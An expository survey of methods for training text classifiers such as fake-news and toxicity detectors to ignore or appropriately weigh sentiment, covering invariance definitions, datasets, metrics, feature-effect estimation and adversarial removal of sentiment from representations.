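# Training text classifiers to ignore sentiment

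## What it means for a classifier to ignore sentiment

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as real and fake news articles or helpful and unhelpful product reviews. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on texts whose categories they already know. Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text. Researchers mostly label it positive, negative or neutral, but some studies use more specific emotions such as anger or joy.

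A classifier ignores sentiment when tone alone does not change its verdict. Tone and category often go together. In *Truth of Varying Shades* (2017), Rashkin, Choi and colleagues compared trusted news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. They found strongly subjective words about 1.5 times as often in the unreliable articles, and swear words seven times as often. A classifier that learns from such articles can score well by relying on tone, but it will then miss a false story written calmly and may flag a true one written with feeling.

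X usually denotes the text, Y its true label, and Z the nuisance attribute, a property of the text that should not affect the prediction. Here Z is sentiment. The classifier is a function f, and f(X) is its prediction. In an example from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), X is a product review on a shopping site, Y is the number of "helpful" votes it received, and the predicted helpfulness changes when someone edits "Great shoes!" into "Bad shoes!". A spurious correlation is a link between Z and Y that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere.

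Analysts must judge whether sentiment is a nuisance in a given task, because it can't be determined from the data alone. An analyst who writes Z for sentiment has already made that judgement. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) goes further and holds that the label in many language tasks partly depends on features that researchers call spurious.

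### How training picks up tone

Most of these classifiers have two parts. The encoder is a network that turns the text into a list of numbers, the representation h. It is usually a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which already comes with training on large amounts of general text. The output layer turns h into one score per category, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

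h = encoder(X), p = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are weights that training adjusts. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, used this design for their fake-news detector SheepDog, with RoBERTa as the encoder and a single-layer output that gives one score for "real" and one for "fake". Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained only the output layer, using a small language model as a fixed encoder that represented each text as 768 numbers. A large language model can both encode the text and score it. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, asked such a model whether an article was fake or real, then applied softmax to its scores for "fake" and "real" as the next word.

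Training also needs a measure of error, usually the standard cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1. The training program averages the loss over a batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower it, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats.

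The loss does not refer to evidence, sources or tone, so training gives weight to any number in h that lowers the loss by helping to predict Y. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind but dropped to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify by position. Classifying by position and classifying by shape both fitted the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them which rule its designers wanted.

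A classifier can also learn to rely on tone. Suppose a training set has 100 fake and 100 real articles, and 80 of the fake ones and 30 of the real ones are emotional. The rule "emotional means fake" correctly classifies 80 fake and 70 real articles, or 75% of the set. A classifier that uses only tone does best by giving emotional articles a 0.73 probability of being fake (80 of 110) and neutral ones a probability of 0.22 (20 of 90). Its average loss is then 0.56, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that gives every article even odds. Training will therefore lead a classifier to use tone unless other features make it redundant.

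Now suppose someone rewrites every fake article in a neutral tone and leaves the real ones alone. The false claims are still false, but the rule misses all 100 fakes. It still gets 70 real articles right, so its accuracy is 35%, which is worse than random guessing. The average loss of the tone-only classifier rises to 1.03, because a neutral tone used to be a fairly good sign of real news and now 100 of the 170 neutral articles are fake. A working detector also uses other features, so its score usually falls less. For example, RoBERTa lost 21.5 points on one of the tests by Tahmasebi and colleagues.

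A correlation in the data does not prove that a particular classifier uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) collected ten surface cues that correlated with certain labels in a dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They then edited each cue out of the texts and checked whether the predictions changed. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa only six. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that which features a network uses depends partly on how reliably they predict the label and partly on how easily the network can extract them. Tone is probably easy to extract, since so much of it is in single words, but the direct way to test whether a classifier uses tone is to change it and check whether the predictions change.

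### Three meanings of invariance

Researchers who want a classifier to ignore sentiment may mean any of three properties, and the methods differ depending on the property.

A *sentiment-free representation* is an encoder output h from which nobody can recover the text's sentiment, Z. To test for this, a researcher freezes the encoder and trains a new classifier to predict Z from h. If the classifier does better than chance, h still contains information about sentiment, which is called leakage.

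*Independent predictions* is a requirement on the classifier's output alone. The predictions must have the same distribution in every sentiment group, written f(X) ⊥ Z. For example, a fake-news detector must label the same share of emotional articles as fake as it does of neutral ones. Any dataset with sentiment labels is enough to check this, without rewriting any text.

*Counterfactual invariance* concerns a classifier's output on individual texts. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier f counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all sentiments z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would read with sentiment z and everything else unchanged. Checking this directly requires two versions of the same text, but ordinary data contain only one.

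Three imaginary fake-news detectors show how far these properties come apart.

The encoder of the *deaf detector* produces two numbers. One records whether the article names its sources and the other records its tone. The output layer gives the tone a weight of zero, so changing only the tone never changes the prediction. If emotional and neutral articles name their sources equally often, the predictions are also independent of sentiment. The encoder's output, h, still contains the tone.

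The *perfect fact-checker* classifies all 200 articles in the worked example correctly by checking their claims, so rewriting an article in a different tone does not change its verdict. It still labels 73% of the emotional articles and 22% of the neutral ones as fake, because the emotional articles in that set are more often fake. Its representation has to contain the verdict, and a second classifier could correctly predict the tone of 150 of the 200 articles from the verdict alone.

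The *tone-and-topic detector* labels an article fake if it is emotional and about politics, or neutral and about celebrities. If half the articles in each tone are about politics and half are about celebrities, the detector labels half of each group fake, so its predictions are independent of sentiment. If h contains only the prediction, nobody can recover the tone from h either. Yet changing an article's tone but not its topic always flips the prediction.

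| Detector | Sentiment-free representation | Independent predictions | Counterfactual invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf detector | no | yes | yes |
| Perfect fact-checker | no | no | yes |
| Tone-and-topic detector | yes | yes | no |

The only guarantee among these properties is that if h is statistically independent of Z, so is anything the output layer computes from h. The tone-and-topic detector is contrived, but it illustrates a general gap that Veitch and colleagues point out between independence, which concerns distributions over many texts, and counterfactual invariance, which concerns each text. The perfect fact-checker does satisfy a milder condition, since its verdict is independent of tone among the fake articles alone and among the real ones alone. The right form of independence to require depends on how the data arose.

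A classifier that computes the same numbers and gives the same answer for every text has all three of these properties, so they don't make a classifier good. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore distinguishes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, and the classifier passes if its answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that flips the true label, and the classifier passes if its answer changes.

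### Sentiment analysis and adversarial training

In sentiment analysis, sentiment is the label Y, so a classifier that ignored it would be useless. Spurious correlations still occur, but they come from other features. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of the word "Spielberg", which is correlated with positive film reviews because many of the director's films were well liked, but does not itself make a review positive. Eisenstein gives a similar example in which reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so the food is Z and the sentiment is Y. The same mathematics applies, with sentiment as Y instead of Z.

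Adversarial training is easier to confuse with the subject. The term commonly means training on inputs that someone has altered so as to make the classifier fail, and Tahmasebi and colleagues use "adversarial" in roughly this sense for their own detector AdSent, which they train on neutralised articles, and for SheepDog, which trains on articles in altered styles. But this is a procedure, and sentiment invariance is a property that the procedure may or may not produce. Developers can train on altered inputs that have little to do with tone, such as texts with typing errors. They can also pursue invariance without altering any text, for instance with a penalty on the predictions. (A further use of the word, for a second classifier that tries to detect sentiment in the representation, belongs to another family of methods.)

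The kind of alteration used in training matters a good deal. Wu and colleagues tested UDA, which trains a BERT classifier to give consistent predictions on copies of a text that have been translated into another language and back. On news articles that a language model had rewritten in other publishers' styles, UDA scored 62.2, compared with 56.4 for plain BERT. SheepDog, which used a BERT encoder and was trained on deliberate changes of style, scored 80.4. These scores are for style, of which sentiment is only a part, and SheepDog also has a second training signal. Still, they suggest that general-purpose perturbation adds only a little robustness to a specific change.

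### The recurring tasks and the news datasets

Four tasks come up often. Veracity classification separates real news articles from fake ones. Helpfulness classification predicts whether readers will find a review useful, using labels that come from readers' votes; Grunenwald and colleagues used a balanced set of 100,000 Amazon book reviews. Stance classification identifies whether a text supports or opposes a claim, person or policy. For example, "So relieved they cancelled the motorway" is positive in tone but opposes the motorway. Toxicity classification detects abusive comments. One dataset that Wang and Culotta used contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where human raters had marked those that were rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of the discussion. Tone is harder to set aside in toxicity classification than in the other tasks, because hostility is part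 of what the raters were looking for.

Research on veracity relies heavily on three datasets: PolitiFact, GossipCop and Labeled Unreliable News (LUN). *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) describes the repository that contains the first two, and LUN comes from Rashkin and colleagues. Experiments often use the smaller, balanced versions that Wu and colleagues drew from these datasets.

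| Dataset | Subject | Full collection | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | US politics | 432 fake, 624 real | 225 of each |
| GossipCop | celebrities | 5,323 fake, 16,817 real | 3,958 of each |
| LUN | mostly politics | 60,481 unreliable, 13,995 trusted | 3,750 of each |

The labels mean different things in the three datasets. For PolitiFact, journalists and subject experts at the fact-checking site of that name assessed each story. GossipCop was a fact-checking site for entertainment news that scored stories from 0 to 10, and Shu and colleagues labelled every story with a score below 5 as fake. Almost 90% of the site's stories scored below 5, so they took all their real news from another outlet, E! Online. In LUN, an article's label depends only on its source, and no one checked the articles individually. The unreliable articles come from seven websites, including the satirical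 paper *The Onion* and the propaganda site *Natural News*, and the trusted ones come from Gigaword, an archive of newswire text.

A classifier can do well on GossipCop by recognising the house style of E! Online, and on LUN by recognising a handful of websites. Tone is part of any house style. High scores on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned to tell true from false.

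PolitiFact has better labels but very few articles. Wu and colleagues trained on the older 80% of PolitiFact and GossipCop and tested on the most recent 20%. For PolitiFact, that leaves 90 test articles, so each misclassified article lowers accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. For LUN, they report a random split but also state that no publisher appears in both the training and test articles. The original LUN split kept publishers separate, but a random split of the pooled articles ordinarily would not, so it is unclear how unfamiliar their LUN test articles are.

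### Scores and kinds of test

Papers usually report results as macro F1. For each class, precision is the share of correct answers among the texts that the classifier put into that class, and recall is the share of that class that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) gives the common definition of macro F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores of the classes. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the same name is also used for a second formula, which averages precision and recall across classes before taking the harmonic mean. They showed that the two scores can differ by as much as 50 points.

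In the worked example, the tone rule starts with an F1 of 76.2 on fake articles and 73.7 on real ones, for a macro F1 of 74.9, almost the same as its accuracy. After the rewriting, its F1 is zero on fake articles and 51.9 on real ones, so macro F1 falls to 25.9, while accuracy is 35. Failing on one class lowers macro F1 more than accuracy, and a change of tone tends to cause this kind of failure.

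The usefulness of a test score depends on the test articles. A test on familiar data uses unseen articles from the same source as the training set, with all the same regularities. Wang and Culotta note that spurious correlations often do no harm there, because they hold in the test articles too. Such a test can even favour a classifier that relies on these shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues planted shortcuts in three text datasets, in three ways each, and compared standard training with a method that discards features whose predictive value varies between training sources. Standard training scored higher in all nine comparisons on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. When they reversed the link between shortcut and label, it scored lower in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Their shortcuts were mostly not sentiment, but the same arithmetic applies to the emotional articles above.

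A test on unseen data uses unaltered articles from another source. Rashkin and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier to sort articles into trusted news, satire, hoax and propaganda. It reached an F1 of 0.91 on articles from the websites it had trained on and 0.65 on articles from other websites, where guessing gives 0.26. Tahmasebi and colleagues run this kind of test by training a classifier on PolitiFact and testing it on LUN.

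An attack is a deliberate alteration of the test articles, such as the neutral rewriting in the worked example. It is unseen only if the training included no alterations of that kind. For a detector trained on neutralised articles, neutral rewriting is a known attack, so a good score shows only that the detector can handle an attack it was trained on. Tahmasebi and colleagues therefore also tested AdSent on real news in the style of the *National Enquirer* and *The Sun* and on fake news in the style of CNN and *The New York Times*, none of which had been part of its training.

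## The case for keeping sentiment as evidence

Many researchers who build fake-news detectors treat sentiment as evidence rather than a nuisance. They measure the emotion in a text and give it to the classifier as extra input. In their view, emotional language helps false news persuade people, so the correlation between tone and falsehood is not a coincidence, and a classifier that ignores this predictive cue will make more mistakes.

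### How strongly tone goes with falsehood

False news might sound different because lying unintentionally affects word choice. Nokhbeh Zaeem, Li and Barber (2020), in *On Sentiment of Online Fake News*, cite psychological research in which liars used more negative-emotion words. The difference might also be deliberate. According to Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, people who fabricate news choose an emotional tone to mask unverified content and make it spread faster. Psychologists have also studied how emotion affects readers. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites a paper by Martel, Pennycook and Rand titled "Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news".

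To measure the link between sentiment and truth, Nokhbeh Zaeem and colleagues ran three sentiment-analysis programs on 95,638 texts from seven collections of news and social media posts, then calculated Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. Among pairs of texts that differ in both truth and tone, gamma is the share in which the truer text is more positive minus the share in which it is more negative, so 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. In every significant result, negative texts were more often false than positive ones. Gamma ranged from 0.037, which is close to no association, to 0.475.

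These results come from four collections, because two of the original seven were too small to show anything and a third was a subset of another. One program found no significant link in *Liar*, a collection of 12,791 fact-checked statements. The figures below come from AFINN, a program that adds up emotional scores for individual words.

| Tone of the text | Fake share, PolitiFact | Fake share, GossipCop |
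|---|---|---|
| Negative | 69% (211 of 307) | 28% (1,405 of 5,014) |
| Neutral | 28% (165 of 596) | 26% (2,689 of 10,293) |
| Positive | 37% (56 of 153) | 18% (1,229 of 6,821) |
| All | 41% | 24% |

On PolitiFact, where gamma reaches 0.475, the rule "negative means fake" classifies 70% of the texts correctly, compared with 59% for calling everything real. On GossipCop, the link between negative tone and fake texts is just as statistically significant, but most texts are real whatever their tone, so the best rule that uses only tone is to call everything real. Tone can still help when combined with other evidence, because a negative tone multiplies the odds that a text is fake by 3.2 on PolitiFact and by 1.2 on GossipCop.

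Even the direction of the link is uncertain outside these collections. Nokhbeh Zaeem and colleagues mention a widely cited study by Castillo and colleagues, which found that low-credibility news expressed more positive and negative emotion, particularly positive.

### Detectors that use emotion

In *Sentiment Aware Fake News Detection*, Ajao, Bhowmik and Zargari (2019) added a single sentiment feature, the ratio of negative to positive words, to a fake news detector. They reported good improvements over text-only methods on a Twitter dataset.

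Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection*, used a much richer description of emotion. For each post they recorded the output of an emotion classifier, the frequency and intensity of words from emotion dictionaries, an overall sentiment score, and signals such as emoticons and exclamation marks. This gives 52 numbers for an English post and 66 for a Chinese one. The dictionary scores account for negation and intensifiers. In "I am not very joyful today", "joyful" is one word in six, "very" doubles its score and "not" reverses it, so the sentence scores −1/3 for happiness. They did the same for up to 100 of the earliest comments, took the average and the maximum, and subtracted the comments' numbers from the post's to get what they call the emotion gap. The detector receives all of this alongside its usual representation of the text.

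They tested the features on RumourEval-19, a set of 446 rumours from Twitter and Reddit, and on two sets of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. These are the macro F1 scores with BERT as the detector:

| Test set | BERT alone | With the post's emotion | With the comments' emotion | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RumourEval-19 | 27.2 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 34.6 |
| Weibo-16 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
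| Weibo-20, random split | 90.0 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| Weibo-20, newest posts | 72.2 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 73.4 |

The full set of features helps in every row. The post's own emotion, the only part that corresponds to sentiment as a property of the text, helps in two rows and hurts in the other two. Zhang and colleagues write that every component improves every detector, but their BERT scores on Weibo-20 contradict this. The RumourEval-19 gains are also uncertain because that test set has only 81 posts.

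Comments on a post are a different kind of evidence from the post's tone. In one of the paper's examples, a user cheerfully announces that the Japanese prime minister has resigned, and commenters reply angrily that nobody should believe such rumours. They are angry partly because they have already spotted the falsehood. A detector could use their reaction even if it completely ignored the tone of the post.

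Some researchers also hoped that emotion would help detectors cope with unfamiliar news. In *Emotion-guided Cross-domain Fake News Detection using Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Choudhry, Khatri and colleagues (2022) trained one encoder both to tell fake news from real and to name the emotion in the text. The second task pushes the encoder to represent emotion, which is the opposite of training it to ignore sentiment. They trained on one dataset and tested on another, in six combinations. With six basic emotions as labels, the extra task raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 1.3 to 20.1 percentage points.

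Accuracy without the emotion task was very low, though, ranging from 36.3% to 52.7%. In five of the six combinations, tossing a coin would have done about as well or better. When Choudhry and colleagues also trained the encoder to hide which dataset a text came from, the emotion task raised accuracy in five combinations and lowered it from 56% to 54% in the sixth. The best result, 80.5%, was on GossipCop. They don't give the class balance of their test sets, but on the full GossipCop collection, a program that calls every article real scores 76%. Their results suggest that learning about emotion can help a weak detector on new data, but not that it makes the detector good.

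Researchers have kept using emotion features since then. *ExTax* (2026) presents a disinformation detector built on taxonomies of persuasion, emotion and narrative roles. *RAAR* (2026) cites RAEmoLLM, a 2025 method that uses emotional information when giving a large language model worked examples for judging misinformation in unfamiliar domains. Guo and colleagues still describe emotional signals as an important direction in fake-news research, even though their paper is about the risks of relying on them.

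### Toxicity, where tone may be part of the label

Sentiment is easier to defend as evidence of toxicity than of veracity, because a claim is true or false however anyone phrases it. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) examined a public RoBERTa toxicity classifier trained on more than 1.8 million online comments. They added a sentence of the form "They are ___" to random tweets, filling the blank with adjectives from five levels of sentiment, 100 per level. Then they measured how much the predicted probability of toxicity changed.

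| Sentence added | Average change in toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| Very negative | +0.22 |
| Negative | +0.12 |
| Neutral | +0.01 |
| Positive | 0 |
| Very positive | −0.01 |
| Profane | +0.27 |

The classifier gave "I saw these people." a probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raised it to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful." left it at 0.01. Very negative sentences also raised the probability of "insult" by 0.17, but barely affected "threat" or "obscene".

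The numbers alone can't show whether this is bias, because Nejadgholi and colleagues did not ask people to rate the tweets with and without the added sentence. If human ratings had risen by as much, the classifier would have been right. Often they probably would have risen, since calling people terrible is rude, and rudeness is much of what raters mean by toxicity. The added sentence also changes more than the tone, because it makes a new, hostile statement about somebody. But "they" might be computers, and "I don't like these computers. They are terrible." is harmless, so a classifier that reacts to the adjective without regard to its target has learned a shortcut.

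Nejadgholi and colleagues treat negative sentiment as a legitimate signal of toxicity, though neither necessary nor sufficient for it. "Muslims are grieving" is negative but not abusive, and "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult that contains a compliment. They attribute the bias to differences in how the classifier uses sentiment for different groups. They tested this by measuring how often a small step in the representation towards a given sentiment about a given group raised the toxicity score. With "these people" as the subject, the score rose for negative adjectives and not for positive ones, as it should. With gay people, Black people or Muslims as the subject, even very positive adjectives tended to raise it. With disabled people as the subject, even very negative adjectives did not raise it, so the classifier's error there was to ignore sentiment.

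### Matching the real effect of a feature

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, generalize this kind of example. Suppose a classifier must tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and some reviews contain a rating such as "8/10". A classifier that relies on the rating too much will misread a hostile review that contains a high number. But when the wording is ambiguous, the rating is useful evidence, and a classifier trained to ignore it will do worse. There is also a theorem that an invariant predictor may discard useful information. Bansal and Sharma conclude that the classifier's reliance on a feature should equal the feature's real effect on the label, which may or may not be zero.

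They define that effect as the average change in the true label when someone changes the feature and leaves the rest of the text alone:

τ = E[Y | X, do(T = 1)] − E[Y | X, do(T = 0)]

Here T is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, X is the rest of the text (elsewhere X is the whole text), and "do" means that someone sets the feature by hand. The obvious way to estimate τ is to train an ordinary classifier, flip the feature in each text, and average the change in its predictions. This usually overestimates τ, because the classifier has also learned the spurious part of the correlation. Bansal and Sharma therefore add a correction based on the classifier's errors, with more weight on texts where the feature appears in an unusual context. A comment with the word "kill" among other violent words gets a weight of about 1.7, and one with "kill" in a less expected context gets about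 6.1. In one test, they planted a word that had a known effect of 50 percentage points and was strongly correlated with another property of the text. The obvious estimate was off by 17.4 points and the corrected one by 1.5.

Their method, Feature Effect Augmentation (FEAG), then makes a copy of each training text with the feature flipped and changes some of the labels to match τ. Suppose τ is 15 percentage points, meaning that adding a word raises the chance of toxicity by that much, and 60% of the comments without the word are harmless. FEAG adds the word to copies of these comments and relabels a quarter of the harmless copies as toxic, which is 15% of all the copies. Setting τ to zero leaves the labels unchanged, which trains the classifier towards ignoring the feature.

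Bansal and Sharma report overall accuracy and the average accuracy across four groups, one for each combination of label and feature. The group average gives the rare groups, in which the feature suggests the wrong label, as much weight as the common ones. The table gives BERT's overall accuracy, then its group average.

| Dataset and feature | Standard training | FEAG, effect set to zero | FEAG, estimated effect | Feature deleted |
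|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, planted word | 87.8 / 51.0 | 87.0 / 52.0 | 87.6 / 52.4 | 82.8 / 61.2 |
| Toxic comments, "kill" | 79.4 / 65.2 | 78.9 / 65.9 | 79.7 / 66.3 | 78.4 / 66.0 |
| Film reviews, high rating | 89.0 / 56.3 | 89.3 / 68.0 | 89.4 / 63.4 | 78.7 / 76.8 |

The clearest support for this argument is in the last column, where deleting the rating from film reviews lowers overall accuracy by 10.3 points. But in the test reviews, as in the training reviews, the rating agrees with the label about 90% of the time. On negative reviews with a high rating, deleting the rating raises accuracy from 5.8% under standard training to 79.4%. Whether the deletion is a mistake depends on how common such reviews will be when the classifier is in use.

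The evidence for FEAG over invariance is weaker. With BERT, using the estimated effect beat setting it to zero by less than one point of overall accuracy on each dataset, and its group average on film reviews was 4.6 points lower. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, the advantage in overall accuracy on film reviews grew to 1.8 points, again with a lower group average. Setting the effect to zero also failed to make BERT invariant to the rating. BERT correctly classified only 33.3% of negative reviews with a high rating, compared with 79.4% when the rating was removed, so it still relied heavily on the rating.

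None of these experiments treated sentiment as a nuisance feature. Their features were single words and numbers, which a program can insert or delete cleanly. Bansal and Sharma acknowledge that errors in the altered texts would distort the estimated effect, and altering the tone of a whole article leaves much more room for error than deleting "8/10". The principle seems methodologically right to me, but these experiments don't show how much a sentiment-invariant toxicity classifier would lose.

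### A cue that the author controls

Opponents of sentiment features reply that however strongly sentiment correlates with falsehood, the author of a false story can choose its tone. Tahmasebi and colleagues point out that large language models have made this very easy, since a single prompt can tell a model to rewrite an article in another tone without changing any facts. They found that detectors tend to label neutral articles real and emotional ones fake, so an author could make a false story more likely to pass as real by giving it a neutral tone. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the PolitiFact test articles in a happy tone, SheepDog's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 71.7%.

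The PolitiFact counts have the same weakness as the invented articles in the earlier worked example. If the people who wrote the 211 negative fakes rewrote them neutrally, the rule "negative means fake" would drop from 70% accuracy to 50%, and every remaining negative text would be real. The 69% fake share among negative texts reflects how people wrote when they weren't trying to evade such a detector.

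Defenders can reply that if emotional language makes false news spread, an author who removes it to fool the detector also loses readers, because the detector and the readers see the same text. The detector would then do some good even when evaded, since the false story would spread less. None of the studies here measures how much reach a neutral rewrite loses, so the strength of this argument is hard to judge. It is weaker when authors can convey the emotion another way, such as with a picture. It also doesn't help honest reporters whose angry but accurate articles the detector flags.

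### Would changing the sentiment change the true label?

Bansal and Sharma's definition of a feature's effect also works as a test that needs no training. The test is whether a text's correct label would change if its sentiment changed and everything else stayed the same. The answer depends on whatever determines the label, such as a fact-checker's finding or the raters' instructions, not on what a classifier would predict.

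Sentiment is often evidence of toxicity. "These people are terrible" and "These people are wonderful" deserve different labels, so training a toxicity classifier to ignore sentiment entirely would be a mistake. But a change in sentiment does not always change toxicity. Turning "Muslims are grieving" into "Muslims are celebrating" leaves the comment harmless. A developer can keep sentiment as evidence and still require that it have the same effect for every group of people.

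Stance depends on what the sentiment is about. "So relieved they cancelled the motorway" and "Furious that it took them so long to cancel the motorway" both express opposition to the motorway, though one is positive and the other negative, so a stance classifier should ignore overall tone. Changing "relieved" to "disappointed" in the first example reverses the stance, because it changes how the writer feels about the cancellation itself. Sentiment towards the target is close to being the label, and a method that removes all sentiment will also remove much of the evidence of stance.

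Whether a classifier that predicts the helpfulness of reviews should use sentiment depends on what the developer wants to predict. If the label is the number of votes, and shoppers vote more readily for reviews they agree with, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" may well change the label. If votes are only a stand-in for how much a review helps someone decide, praise and criticism with the same amount of detail should score the same, so the classifier should ignore sentiment.

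Changing an article's tone does not change whether it is true, provided that the edit leaves the claims alone. A false report of a resignation is false whether it sounds delighted or bored. Claims about feelings, such as "the crowd was furious", are an exception, because softening the tone can change what the article asserts. Bansal and Sharma's argument therefore does not support using emotion features in fake-news detection. Emotion does correlate with falsehood there, but the classifier should match the effect of tone on veracity, which is zero. The remaining argument for these features rests on the assumption that people who write false news will keep sounding the way they did in the training data.

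## Removing sentiment from the representation with an adversary

If tone has no effect on whether an article is true, a developer can try to keep it out of the representation. The output layer receives only h, the encoder's list of numbers, so it cannot use information that h does not contain. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) argues that, for any unwanted attribute Z, if h does not predict Z, then the verdict computed from h does not depend on Z. The method is also easy to set up because it needs no rewritten copies of the training texts, just a sentiment label for each one, which a sentiment-analysis program can supply.

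The argument concerns statistical independence over many texts. This independence would rule out a shortcut such as "emotional means fake", but, as the tone-and-topic detector showed, it does not guarantee that a single article will get the same verdict when its tone changes. Most of the evidence concerns whether training can produce a representation that is independent of sentiment.

### The joint objective and gradient reversal

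The usual method trains three parts together. The encoder computes h, the output layer c predicts the label Y from h, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the sentiment Z from h. With L for the cross-entropy loss, the two goals are:

adversary: minimise L(adv(h), Z)

encoder and output layer: minimise L(c(h), Y) − λL(adv(h), Z)

The minus sign makes the encoder's loss fall when the adversary predicts sentiment badly, and λ sets how much this matters relative to predicting the label well.

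Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) developed the technique for images in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Domain adaptation means training a classifier on labelled data of one kind for use on unlabelled data of another kind. For example, a developer may have plenty of labelled synthetic images but only unlabelled photographs. Their second classifier predicted which collection an image came from, and the encoder learned features that made this hard to predict.

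Ordinary training software moves every weight in the direction that lowers a loss. Here the adversary's weights must move to lower the adversary's loss while the encoder's weights move to raise it. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights of its own. On the way forward it passes h along unchanged. On the way back, when the software works out how each weight affects the loss (the gradient), the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before the encoder receives it. They write it as a "pseudo-function" R with two incompatible properties:

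R(h) = h, dR/dh = −λI

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With this layer in place, the software can minimise L(c(h), Y) + L(adv(R(h)), Z). *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) moves λ out of the layer and onto the adversary's loss, so the layer only flips the sign. The encoder gets the same gradient as before, but a small λ now also slows the adversary's learning.

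Suppose, for a single training step, that the encoder and the adversary each have one weight, equal to 1. An emotional text has x = 1 and z = 1. The encoder outputs h = 1 × 1 = 1, and the adversary turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 that the text is emotional. Its loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. The gradient on the encoder weight is the error times the adversary weight times x, or (0.731 − 1) × 1 × 1 = −0.269. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training would raise the encoder weight to 1.027 and make the tone easier for the adversary to detect. Reversal with λ = 1 changes the gradient to +0.269, which lowers the weight to 0.973.

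The adversary learns in the same step, though, and its weight rises to 1.027. This almost cancels the encoder's slight reduction in the weight on tone. The product of the two weights is 0.999, so the adversary's probability is still 0.731.

Now suppose that the neutral texts have x = −1 and z = 0. They produce the same updates, so the calculation holds for the whole training set. If these updates continue, the encoder weight keeps falling and drops below zero on the 24th step. The adversary's weight is still positive at that point, at about 1.43, so the adversary classifies every text wrongly. But h still contains the tone just as clearly, with the opposite sign, and a new classifier with a negative weight would classify every text correctly. The tone is removed only if the encoder weight is exactly zero, and training skipped that value.

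This toy example leaves out the output layer, but it shows that an adversary can fail completely even when the encoder has removed nothing. Ganin and Lempitsky note that the second classifier's loss estimates the difference between two groups only if that classifier is optimal. During training, it always lags behind because the encoder keeps changing.

One remedy is to reward the encoder for making the adversary unsure instead of wrong. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, first train the encoder and output layer normally, then alternate between training the adversary and training the other two parts to minimise

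αL(c(h), Y) + (1 − α)L(adv(h), 0.5)

The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every text a probability of 0.5. In the toy example, this term alone gives the encoder weight a gradient of 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231, and the gradient approaches zero as the weight does. Xia and colleagues found the balance between the terms delicate and chose α = 0.05, which put 95% of the weight on the adversarial term. Developers can also replace the adversary with a penalty on a measured distance between the sentiment groups, such as maximum mean discrepancy.

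### Where researchers reported benefits

In hate-speech detection, annotators are more likely to mark a tweet as abusive if it is in African American English, and classifiers learn to do the same. Xia and colleagues therefore tried to remove dialect, which another program had inferred from the text. They trained on two collections of tweets and measured how often the classifier wrongly labelled harmless tweets in this dialect as offensive or abusive. The second test below uses a separate sample of 20,000 tweets in the dialect, which they assumed to be harmless.

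| Training collection | False positives on its own test tweets | False positives on the separate sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tweets | 20.9% → 17.7% | 16.4% → 14.3% |
| 25,000 tweets | 38.3% → 42.6% | 23.7% → 24.3% |

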